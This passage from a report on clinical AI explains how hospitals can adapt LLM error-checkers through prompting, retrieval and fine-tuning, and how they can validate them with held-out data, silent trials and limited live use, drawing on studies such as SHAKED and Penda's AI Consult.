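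With an LLM checker, a hospital can get similar control by choosing which severity levels interrupt the clinician, as Penda does with its red alerts.

For a tool that outputs a measurement, the simplest correction is to add a constant. In ten of the ultrasound patients, the sonographer had also measured the head on the handheld image itself. The model's figure was lower every time, by 8.12 mm on average. Gao and colleagues estimated the gap from the other patients and added it to each result, which cut the average disagreement to 3.49 mm, about as close as one sonographer gets when measuring the same image twice. The same kind of correction increased disagreement with the hospital measurements from 15.74 mm to 17.43 mm, because there the model was too high for some patients and too low for others. Adding a constant corrects only a consistent bias. Similarly, a new threshold can help a checker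 that flags too much overall, but not one that misreads particular abbreviations.

### Adding retrieved examples to the prompt

Examples in the prompt show the model what counts as an error. With retrieval, software picks different examples for each note. It converts every stored text and the new note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then adds the closest matches to the prompt with their correct answers.

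*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* tested this on MEDEC with nine models in November 2025. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with sensitivity worked out from the accuracy and the false alarm rate:

| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64% | 72% | 68.1% |
| Ten random examples | 67% | 76% | 71.2% |
| Ten similar examples | 67% | 79% | 72.9% |

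Random examples produced about two thirds of the gain. Choosing similar examples reduced false alarms a little further but caught no more errors. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 67.6% without examples to 74.1% with similar ones, but its specificity was still about 52%.

The examples all came from MEDEC's training set, which contains only exam texts. Given these examples, GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% on exam texts and 71.8% on hospital notes, while o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 72.9% and 75.5%. The paper suggests that the examples helped with the abbreviations in hospital notes. This is doubtful because exam texts are more standardised and the paper doesn't report separate scores for each source without the examples. The differences between each model's two scores are also small enough to be due to chance. We therefore don't know whether examples from exams help a checker read hospital notes.

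A hospital could fill the store with its own checked notes instead. For example, a note showing that its clinics don't routinely measure children's blood pressure would address the kind of false alarm Penda saw. Staff can read the examples, delete bad ones and keep the rest when they switch to a newer model. But a wrong answer in the store will mislead the model on similar notes. The prompt would also contain other patients' information, which matters if an outside company runs the model. Li and colleagues add that retrieval depends on having good data for the situation, which is hardest to find for under-represented patients and less common languages.

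### Fine-tuning on public data

Fine-tuning compares the model's output on an example with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference:

New weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error on the training examples rises fastest. A high learning rate or many passes over the examples moves the model further from what it learned before.

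Public data are attractive for adapting a model because developers can use them without any hospital's permission. Early evidence comes from MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition based on MEDEC. Systems trained mainly on exam texts also had to check the Seattle hospital notes. Seventeen teams took part (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task*).

*MediFact at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (Saeed, 2024) describes a system that came second at deciding whether a text contained an error. It classified 73.7% of texts correctly, compared with 65.6% for the organisers' GPT-4 prompt. It used an older and much smaller kind of model than GPT-4, a classifier trained from scratch on word frequencies. Its training data also included the 160 hospital notes the organisers provided for validation.

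The paper doesn't report a separate score for hospital notes, and MediFact could have done very poorly on them despite its overall score of 73.7%. If it had only guessed on the hospital notes, it could still have reached that score by judging 87% of the exam texts correctly. Its design suited the exam texts, because it corrected an error by searching the training data for a nearly identical text. This works when the same exam question appears in both a correct and an incorrect version, but a real patient's note has no matching version to find.

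In *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*, Gema, Lee and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, a small language model already trained on medical literature, on the exam texts. They then tested whether it could mark the exact words that were wrong in other texts containing an error. It succeeded on 58% of exam texts and 6% of hospital notes (five out of 80). Three similar models did no better on the hospital notes. The hospital errors were of a different kind, so format may not fully explain the gap, but testing only on exam texts would not have revealed it.

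The team responded by adding a quarter of the hospital validation notes to the training data. Their final system gave the small model's predictions to GPT-4 as hints and judged 67% of all test texts correctly, barely more than the organisers' GPT-4 prompt did. They didn't report how much the added hospital notes helped.

Newer models have gained more from public data. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), Sun, Teichman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, on synthetic and real chest X-ray reports. They used GPT-4 to generate 828 reports and a version of each with errors, and to insert errors into copies of 307 real reports from a public Boston collection. They trained the model on about 80% of these reports and tested it on the rest.

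| Type of error | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Positive predictive value before | Positive predictive value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" added or left out | 59% | 69% | 80% | 87% |
| Left and right swapped | 89% | 72% | 51% | 83% |
| Finding or measurement altered | 61% | 64% | 50% | 91% |
| Word misheard in dictation | 17% | 76% | 73% | 91% |

Fine-tuning raised the larger model's average F1 from 0.538 to 0.780, compared with 0.683 for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B, which is small enough for many hospitals to run, reached 0.749 after the same training. The larger model caught fewer left-right errors than before, but it also raised far fewer false alarms.

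The researchers then ran the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. They kept only the 606 reports in which both models found the same type of error. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. That is a much higher share of correct flags than the three-step radiology checker's one in six. But requiring two models to agree removes many false flags, so the result doesn't show how well the fine-tuned model would do alone. Nobody reviewed the unflagged reports, so the fine-tuned model's sensitivity on real errors is unknown.

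### Fine-tuning on local data

Local data should resemble the notes that the checker will read, but a hospital may have very little checked data. Gao and colleagues measured how much local data their ultrasound model needed. They traced the skull by hand on 28 handheld ultrasound images and used the tracings as training labels. For each of 18 patients, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on other people's images, then tested it on that patient. They repeated this with five random selections of images for each training set size and kept the number of training steps the same.

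| Local training images | Average error against tracing | Average error against hospital measurement | Errors over 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified model) | 9.49 mm | 17.06 mm | 5.6% |
| 2 | 11.79 mm | 18.38 mm | 10.0% |
| 4 | 10.59 mm | 17.94 mm | 7.8% |
| 8 | 9.53 mm | 16.93 mm | 6.7% |
| 16 | 9.53 mm | 15.69 mm | 4.4% |
| 27 | 8.67 mm | 16.00 mm | 3.3% |

Fine-tuning on two local images made the model worse. It trained on the same two heads for 600 steps and fitted them at the expense of the general shape it had learned from the Dutch images. Among the fine-tuned models, error fell by about 0.75 mm with each doubling of the local data, but none of them clearly improved on the unmodified model. The best result against the hospital measurements, an improvement of 1.37 mm with 16 images, could easily be due to chance.

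The researchers explain this result by saying that there was little error left to remove. The tracings differed from the hospital measurements by 10.44 mm on average, so a model that copied them perfectly would still appear wrong by that much. At most about 6.6 mm of the error was removable, and the best fine-tuned model removed a fifth of that. This is only part of the explanation, because the unmodified model differed from the tracings by 9.49 mm, four times its error on the Dutch images. The study was also too small to detect an improvement of less than about 3 mm. If the trend continued, it would take about 430 local images to improve on the 27-image result by 3 mm.

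These numbers come from one clinic, one probe and a tiny model, and the person who made the tracings was not an expert and could see the hospital measurements. A hospital can't use them to estimate how many notes an LLM needs. But it should always compare a fine-tuned model with the original, because these results show that fine-tuning on a little local data can make a model worse.

Unlabelled records can help too. Guo and colleagues continued training the Stanford model on local records using its original task, predicting the next event in a patient's history, which needs no reviewers. They then fitted a simple local classifier for each of eight outcomes, including death, a long stay and anaemia.

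| Average AUROC over eight outcomes | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model built locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, no further training | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, continued training | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the model with continued training was clearly better than the conventional one. It matched the conventional model's average with 128 labelled patients per outcome, fewer than 1% of those available. It also needed 60% to 90% less local data than a similar model built from scratch. This approach could suit error-checkers, since every hospital has plenty of notes but few confirmed errors. However, the study covered predictions from coded records. The conventional model also predicted long stays better in Toronto.

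For sepsis, the best evidence is the comparison of Epic's two models, in which the locally trained version did better at every site. The versions also differ in other ways, so local training may not explain all of the improvement. The hospitals still needed different thresholds.

### What fine-tuning can break

The model with two ultrasound images overfitted, learning the details of a few cases instead of a general pattern. The new training probably also overwrote what the model knew, a problem called forgetting. Yang and colleagues tried to limit forgetting with a low learning rate, and suggest freezing some of the weights in larger models. Sun and colleagues used QLoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of added ones. Even so, their fine-tuned model usually did worse when the prompt included examples. With four examples, its F1 for negation errors fell from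 0.769 to 0.646 or lower. A fine-tuned model may therefore stop benefiting from the less intrusive methods.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model that local mistakes are correct. In ten of the 28 ultrasound cases, the hospital record clearly didn't belong to the image. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in training by using their own tracings, but a team that trained directly on the hospital's records would have used wrong answers for more than a third of the images. Synthetic data can also be wrong. Two doctors checked a sample of the synthetic radiology reports and found that GPT-4 had inserted the intended error in 95% of the left-right cases but only 63% of the negation cases.

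An error-checker fine-tuned on local data is especially at risk of learning local mistakes. Suppose doctors on a ward rarely reduce a drug's dose for patients with weak kidneys, and reviewers from the same ward mark those notes as correct. A checker fine-tuned on those labels would learn to accept a mistake it should catch. A pharmacist or reviewers from outside the ward would be more likely to notice it.

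Hospitals often can't share a model they have trained on patient records, because models can reveal parts of their training data. Li and colleagues point out that this prevents training one model at several hospitals in turn. A small hospital may also be unable to use a larger neighbour's fine-tuned checker.

A checker fine-tuned at one hospital might be less accurate at another, although the loss can be small. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, built a language model called Lang1 from internet text and the notes of NYU Langone Health in New York. They fine-tuned one copy to predict readmissions from New York notes and another from Boston notes. On Boston patients, the New York copy's AUROC was 0.012 lower than the Boston copy's. An ordinary Llama model of the same size did slightly better in Boston when fine-tuned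 on New York notes than on Boston notes, probably because New York had more labelled examples. A large set of notes from elsewhere can therefore be more useful than a small local one.

### Adapting in use or in training

Li and colleagues want models that adjust to new settings without retraining. Their main argument is that nobody can prepare training data for every combination of disease, population and workflow. Fine-tuning also needs carefully checked examples, which often leave out rare conditions, and it can make a model worse at other tasks. They also consider today's prompting and retrieval too limited, because both depend on someone supplying the right instructions or documents. Their paper describes a goal but does not test a model that meets it.

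The best reply comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested models on five predictions from hospital notes: readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, other illnesses and whether the insurer would refuse to pay. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-weight version of Lang1 had an average AUROC of 0.852, while a fine-tuned Llama model 70 times its size reached 0.805. Without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, which is 671 times as large, reached 0.725 and GPT-4o reached 0.595. Lang1 did no better than guessing on these tasks before fine-tuning, so pretraining on millions of local notes was not enough on its own. Training Lang1 cost about $180,000 in computing, and the patients' data never left the hospital.

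This is good evidence for fine-tuning when the answer depends on local facts. Whether an insurer refuses a claim depends on its rules and the hospital's paperwork, which a model can't learn from textbooks. Fine-tuning helped less with predicting deaths, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.942 without it and Lang1 scored 0.959 with it. The researchers think this is because published medical literature already describes the warning signs. That literature also contains most of what an error-checker needs to know, such as which drugs interact. The general models in the comparison were old by 2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

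Error labels are also harder to get than readmission labels, because a hospital automatically learns which patients came back within 30 days but must pay clinicians to read notes and find the errors. It would also have to repeat the fine-tuning each time it replaced its model. Most hospitals should therefore first adapt a checker by changing its prompt. Fine-tuning is worth considering if a clear performance gap remains and the hospital has hundreds of confirmed errors to train on.

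### Keeping test data separate

A team cannot validate a model on the same data it used to adapt the model. This applies to every method in this section, and it rules out notes used only to set a threshold, fill the example store or choose between prompts. Suppose a hospital tries 20 prompts on the same 100 notes, and each prompt would be right 75% of the time in the long run. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 83% through luck, then fall back to 75% on new notes.

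Test data can easily leak into a system that uses public data. WangLab, a team from the University of Toronto, won MEDIQA-CORR 2024 and judged 86.5% of texts correctly, almost 13 percentage points more than MediFact. Its system drew on MedQA, a public set of exam questions that the organisers had used to make most of the test texts. Ben Abacha and colleagues therefore flagged its results, and those of one other team, for possible use of test data.

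A hospital can avoid this by dividing its notes into three sets before it starts: one to train on or retrieve from, one to choose settings, and one to test the final version. Yang and colleagues did this at three of their four hospital groups, with 60% of patients in the first set and 20% in each of the others. All of a patient's notes should go into the same set, because doctors copy text from one note to the next. Sorting by patient number may not ensure this, since Gao and colleagues found one fetus in their data under two numbers. Testing on notes written after all the others, as Jiang and colleagues did, is better still, because the hospital will use the checker only on future notes.

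A hospital with very few checked notes can instead hold out one patient at a time, as in the ultrasound study. This shows how well the method works on average, but the hospital then trains its final model on all the notes and has none left to test it on. If a hospital with a separate test set adjusts the prompt after a poor result, it needs new notes for the next test, because it has used the old ones for adaptation.

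## Validating a checker at the hospital that will use it

Once a hospital has adapted a checker, it needs to test the finished version, first on past notes and then on live ones. Published advice covers most of the steps, though no single guideline lists them all. The remaining steps in the table are inferences from failures in earlier experiments.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List every format the checker will read | Inference from the format experiments |
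| 2. Check that each field reaches the checker intact | Published guidance |
| 3. Fix the model version and the prompt | Published guidance for the model, inference for the prompt |
| 4. Define an error and set pass marks | Published guidance for limits in live use, inference for the earlier tests |
| 5. Test on past local records kept apart from any tuning | Published guidance |
| 6. Run a silent trial | Published guidance |
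| 7. Have clinicians judge the flags and a random sample of unflagged notes | Published guidance for comparing outputs with the clinical facts, inference for the sample |
| 8. Report results by ward, format and patient group | Published guidance for patient groups and settings, inference for formats |
| 9. Start with limited use | Published guidance |

### Formats and missing fields

The list of formats should cover every input to the checker, such as ward templates, emergency notes, dictated letters, laboratory results and summaries from other hospitals. It should also give each format's share of the notes and any planned changes, such as a new template. For each format, staff can then take about 20 notes and compare what the clinician sees on screen with the text the model receives, looking for dropped units, cut-off paragraphs and drugs whose codes did not convert.

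A test on past records can miss these faults because hospitals often store a tidied copy of their data. Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured the difference at the University of Michigan in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), using a model that predicted which inpatients would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They ran the model silently for a year on a live data feed covering 26,864 hospital stays. They then ran it again on data for the same stays from the research database, which receives data between a day and a week late.

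| Data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stored data, previous year | 0.778 |
| Stored data, trial year | 0.783 |
| Live feed, trial year | 0.767 |

This design separates two possible causes of a fall in accuracy:

Total fall = fall due to the passage of time + fall due to the data feed

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The new year's patients were no harder for the model than the previous year's, so the live feed accounts for the whole fall in performance. The fall is small enough to be due to chance, but the live and stored feeds did differ. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the two versions, and 20% differed more than 1% of the time. The live feed also failed on 10 of 356 days, when patients got no score. In the first half of the trial, replacing the live medication history with the stored one raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, more than replacing any other group of inputs. A hospital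 that wants a checker to catch prescribing errors should therefore examine its medication feed first.

Any hospital can repeat this comparison by saving exactly what the checker received, extracting the same visits from the archive a few weeks later and running the checker on both. Doctors also amend their notes, so a finished note may include a late test result or a corrected diagnosis that nobody had when the checker would have run.

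### Fixing the version and the pass marks

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about drugs for an irregular heartbeat, recommends locking the model so that nobody changes it during the silent trial. With an LLM checker, the hospital should also lock the prompt and any store of examples, since changing only the prompt greatly altered GPT-5's accuracy on MEDEC. If an outside company hosts the model, the contract should require notice before each update.

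The hospital must also define in advance what counts as an error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the share of real AI-drafted notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) show a practical way to settle on a standard in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. Their LLM system searches notes at Mass General Brigham for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Before the system was tested, a physician and a research coordinator both labelled batches of 10 to 20 notes, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the instructions until their agreement score passed 0.70 for every side effect.

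A hospital should write down its pass marks before anyone sees a result, because after spending months on a tool it will be tempted to accept whatever the tool scores. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, practical standards for when to act and how often to check are still incomplete, so each hospital has to choose its own.

The net benefit formula gives a starting point. With the invented values from the first hospital in that example and a sensitivity of 85%, the checker's net benefit is zero at a specificity of 12% if accepting a false flag does a harm of 0.2, and at 76% if the harm is 1. A specificity of 12% is unrealistic, because clinicians facing that many false flags would stop reading them. A limit on flags per doctor per day guards against this. A hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 80% overall and 70% in every format,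 with no more than three flags per doctor per day.

### How many records to read

A sensitivity measured on a few errors could be far from the true figure. The number of records with errors needed for a given margin, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

Records with errors = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

For a sensitivity of 0.85 and a margin of 5 percentage points:

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 196

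Nobody knows in advance which records contain errors, so reviewers have to read many more than 196 records to find 196 with errors. If 5% of records contain an error, they need to read about 3,900 (196 / 0.05).

| Margin | Records with errors | Records to read if 15% contain an error | If 5% do | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | about 330 | 980 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 196 | about 1,300 | about 3,900 | 19,600 |
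| 3 points | 545 | about 3,600 | 10,900 | 54,500 |

Reviewers would not need to read any more records to estimate specificity. A sample of 3,900 would include about 3,700 error-free records, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point.

A busy hospital writes 3,900 notes within days, so most of the work is reviewing them. If two clinicians each spend three minutes on every note, the review takes 390 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

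Planting errors in local notes reduces the number of notes needed to 196, because the team already knows where the errors are. But planted errors can make a checker look more accurate than it is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same model scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.827 on those in MEDEC. On real notes from commercial products, detections and false alarms both rose steeply at the thresholds set on the benchmark. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing formats, as in the paired format test, than for estimating sensitivity or setting a threshold.

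### The notes that the checker passed

Reviewing only the flagged notes saves time, but it cannot show how many errors the checker missed, because those errors are in the unflagged notes. Suppose a silent trial covers 10,000 notes, of which 500 contain an error, and the checker has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. It raises 425 true flags and 950 false ones. Reviewers who read all 1,375 flagged notes would find that 31% of the flags are correct. They would get the same 31% if the checker had missed 750 errors instead of 75.

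They therefore need a random sample of the 8,625 unflagged notes. If they read 1,000 and find nine errors, they can estimate the total missed:

Missed errors = 9 / 1,000 × 8,625 = about 78

Sensitivity = 425 / (425 + 78) = about 84%

But nine is a small number, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 92%. Narrowing that range to about five points either way would require reading around 3,000 unflagged notes. This saves little reading compared with the 3,900 records in the table, because missed errors are rare and reviewers have to read many notes to find them.

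Reviewers should not know which notes the checker flagged. Gallifant and colleagues randomly varied whether 17 research staff saw an AI system's answers while labelling notes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the staff's agreement on the severity of side effects was 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.51 on another without the answers, and 0.85 and 0.82 with them. Their accuracy on severity rose only from 80% to 84%, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that agreement rose largely because the staff anchored on the same answers. Reviewers who see a checker's flags could similarly agree with each other, and with the checker, when all of them are wrong. Mixing flagged and unflagged notes without marking which are which avoids this.

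A reviewer may also find an error that still threatens a patient. The hospital should decide before the trial who will contact the treating doctor when this happens, and should record each case.

### One failing format

A checker can pass on average and still be useless for some notes. These results from 200 errors are invented:

| Format | Errors | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed ward notes | 140 | 126 | 90% |
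| Emergency department template | 40 | 35 | 88% |
| Summaries from other hospitals | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| **All** | **200** | **169** | **84.5%** |

The checker passes the overall mark of 80%, but it misses most of the errors in summaries from other hospitals. This failure doesn't show in the average because only a tenth of the errors are in that format. If the hospital merged with a neighbour and received many more of these summaries, the average would fall without any change to the checker.

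With eight of 20 errors caught, the checker's true sensitivity on these summaries is very likely between 19% and 64%. That whole range is below the 70% threshold for a single format, so even 20 errors are enough to reveal a problem this large. The hospital could then exclude these summaries from the checker or convert them to a format it reads better. A good result on 20 errors would be much weaker evidence that the format is safe. To measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs about 49 errors in each format, so it should review extra notes in the rare formats. It should then weight each format by its true share of notes when calculating the average.

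The same applies to wards and patient groups. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats checks across demographic and contextual subgroups as a core requirement for ethics approval of a silent trial. It also calls for stress tests with unfamiliar inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. For a text checker, the unfamiliar inputs could include a nearly empty note, a note partly in another language and a record so long that the software cuts it off.

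### What silent trials have found

Researchers run silent trials in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value, but far fewer checked the AI's outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures "that weren't clinically useful". No formal guidelines for silent trials existed at the time, but an international group called CANAIRI is writing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool.

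McCradden also worked on one of the clearest cases of a silent trial changing a tool, described in *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022). At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, the team had built a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys have a blockage that needs surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection but 0.50 in the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys. In the trial, the model flagged every kidney as blocked, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

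The model performed poorly on the new images mainly because of their file type. The training images were JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNG files, which do not. A doctor would hardly notice the difference, but when the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, AUROC rose to 0.84. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more blockages on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised AUROC only to 0.51.

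That repair restored the model's ranking of kidneys but did not fix its threshold, since it still flagged about three quarters of the kidneys that had no blockage. The team retrained the model with the first trial's images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it reached an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%. A hospital that repairs a checker after a silent trial also needs a second trial on new patients. Kwong and colleagues also reported results by sex, with a sensitivity of 100% for girls. But that figure is based on only six blocked kidneys, and a model with a true sensitivity of 54% would catch all six about once in 40 tests.

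The immunotherapy system is closer to an error-checker because it reads notes with an LLM. On 263 past notes, it detected current side effects with an F1 of 0.92. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also cover severity, cause and certainty, so the true fall may be smaller than it looks. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to a wider mix of patients, new record templates and changes in how clinicians write. They did not measure these effects separately, but a paired format test could have isolated the effect of the templates.

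Smaller drops in performance seem common. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data, likely in part because some data that appeared to be available in the archive were not available live. The paper recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent trial rather than on the test with past data.

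Silent trials can also expose faults that have little to do with medical accuracy. *From compute to care* describes an early warning system for general medical patients at an academic hospital. Silent testing and a phased launch revealed unexpected problems with the models and data feeds, and the team made numerous updates before the full launch. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in the NHS, run in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents.

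Published cases probably understate how often a silent trial leads a hospital to drop a tool, because hospitals that do so have little reason to publish, unlike teams that repair their model and can report the result.

### DECIDE-AI and the SHAKED trial

A silent trial cannot show what clinicians will do with the flags, so the next step is limited live use, for example on a few wards for a few weeks. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for such early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions, lists what researchers should describe. Following it makes a study easier to judge but does not mean the tool performed well. The review of heart-rhythm drugs recommends that studies under DECIDE-AI examine how usable the tool is, how often clinicians override it, whether they accept its mistakes and how it disrupts their work.

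An early study of this kind examined SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs. It runs in the emergency departments of Rambam, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. According to American Friends of Rambam's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), it reads a patient's history, symptoms and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and warns of patients who may deteriorate. It does more than check for errors, but some of its warnings serve that purpose. In one case, it alerted doctors to dangerously low potassium in a 13-year-old boy who had come in with muscle pain.

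*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the evaluation of SHAKED published in *Nature Medicine*. The evaluation followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two emergency units working in parallel. One unit worked as usual. Clinicians in the other could open SHAKED and see its output, so this was not a silent trial.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that experts judged appropriate | 99 of 100 |
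| Adverse events detected | 0 |
| Average length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units |
| Time taken by consultations | 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED (P = 0.077, so possibly chance) |
| Clinicians' use of SHAKED | Fell from 68% to 30% over the study |

The safety results are encouraging but limited. The experts judged only SHAKED's suggestions, so the results do not show what it missed. If about half of the patients were in the unit with SHAKED, a tool that harmed one patient in 190 would still have had a 5% chance of harming none of them.

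The fall in use is the most important finding for a hospital planning its own test. The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If a doctor opened it for half of their patients at the start of a shift, that rate implies 21% after four hours and 7% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but crowding later in the shift could have the same effect. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors may have saved the system for cases where they expected it to help. A one-week pilot would have missed most of the decline. With a checker that runs automatically, like Penda's, the same decline might appear as ignored flags, so the hospital should record responses by hour of the shift.

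SHAKED's developers describe much larger benefits than the trial found. In July 2026, after six months of use, they said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). The figures may cover different periods and measures, but the trial is the better guide because it had a comparison unit and the developers' claims come without one.

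Limited use also needs a rule for when to stop. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when required data are missing or its performance falls outside preset limits. It also recommends keeping earlier versions so that staff can return to one that worked. *From compute to care* adds that staff need a plan for when the system goes down. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests starting with lower-risk tasks such as screening documents, with clinicians reviewing whatever the model picks out.

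### What a small hospital can afford

Many small hospitals have neither the data staff nor the 390 hours of clinicians' time needed for this validation. Computing is usually a minor part of the cost. At the 2.1 US cents per note that Gallifant and colleagues paid, checking 3,900 notes would cost about $82. But they warn that small and medium-sized institutions may lack the contracts or equipment to run such a system.

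One proposal is a shared testing service that would employ reviewers and data staff for many hospitals. This would spread the fixed costs of writing instructions and training reviewers, but each hospital would still have to explain its own policies, such as Penda's policy on children's blood pressure.

Hospitals could also pool their results. *Artificial intelligence in Saudi otolaryngology research* proposes this for ear, nose and throat departments in Saudi Arabia, with a national network to coordinate external validation. It suggests federated learning, in which hospitals exchange the model but keep patients' records on site. If ten hospitals each contributed 20 errors, the pooled results would give the checker's average sensitivity to within about five percentage points, but each hospital's own results would give its local sensitivity only to within about 16. The average could also hide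 poor performance at one hospital, just as it can hide poor performance on one format. Pooling therefore works best for hospitals that share a record system and templates.

Vendors could also run the tests. They have the staff and a reason to do it quickly, but they also have an interest in the checker passing. The hospital should therefore choose the notes itself, withhold the answer key until the vendor has submitted the checker's output, and have its own clinicians re-examine a sample of the verdicts.

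A hospital that can do none of this has to rely on results from elsewhere. *Targeted validation* calls the difference between where a checker was tested and where it will be used a "validation gap", and recommends describing it openly. If there is enough data, a hospital can train a model to tell its own records from those used in the test. If the model can't, the two sets are probably alike. This comparison may be too strict for notes, because the model could identify the hospital from a letterhead or template that doesn't affect the checker, but it can still show staff which differences to check.

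LLMs can do some of the work. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses one to write test questions and answers from a hospital's real, de-identified records, so that clinicians don't have to keep updating the test by hand. That benchmark tests whether a model can find information, but an LLM could plant errors in local notes in a similar way. Clinicians would have to confirm each error, since GPT-4 sometimes failed to insert the intended one in the synthetic radiology reports.

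A very small test can rule out the worst failures. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors in each format and rejects any format in which the checker catches 12 or fewer. This would reject 98% of formats in which the checker's true sensitivity is 40%, but only about 10% of those in which it is 75% and fewer than 1% of those in which it is 85%. With four formats, clinicians would need to confirm 80 short notes, which would take a few hours. The hospital should also include some error-free notes from each format, because a checker that flags everything, as the Toronto model did, would catch all 20 errors.

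## Studies of error-checkers in live care

Of the error-checkers in daily use, researchers have most closely followed AI Consult, which runs at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Three studies of its use in 2024 and 2025 measured whether clinicians act on its flags, whether they make fewer mistakes and whether their patients do better. The results apply only partly to hospitals because Penda runs primary care clinics. Its clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, treat coughs, fevers and stomach complaints, usually with no specialist to ask.

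### A button that clinicians had to press

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button and chose one of four kinds of feedback. GPT-4o's response then appeared in a text box. From July to September 2024, clinicians used it in 47% of their 78,366 consultations.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of those consultations. They compared the note before the AI's reply, the reply itself and the final note.

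| | Visits | Share of all 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| The original note contained a risk to the patient | 547 | 37% |
| The AI's advice fully or partly removed a risk | 118 | 8.0% |
| The AI gave potentially harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice fully or partly reached the final note | 67 | 4.6% |

The tool removed or reduced a risk in nearly twice as many visits as it added one. Follow-up found no patients who had been hurt by the harmful advice. But the study had no comparison group, so clinicians might have corrected some of the 118 risks without the tool.

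Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, while the AI's advice reduced only 22% of the risks in the original notes. In 362 visits, the AI gave helpful advice but the clinician kept the risky plan. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

That conclusion may be unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers audited the most serious cases of harmful advice, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to follow helpful advice. The simpler explanation is that clinicians mostly kept to their plans, since they made no AI-related change in 62% of visits. Endorsing a wrong plan is still a failure in a checker, because the clinician may stop looking for the mistake.

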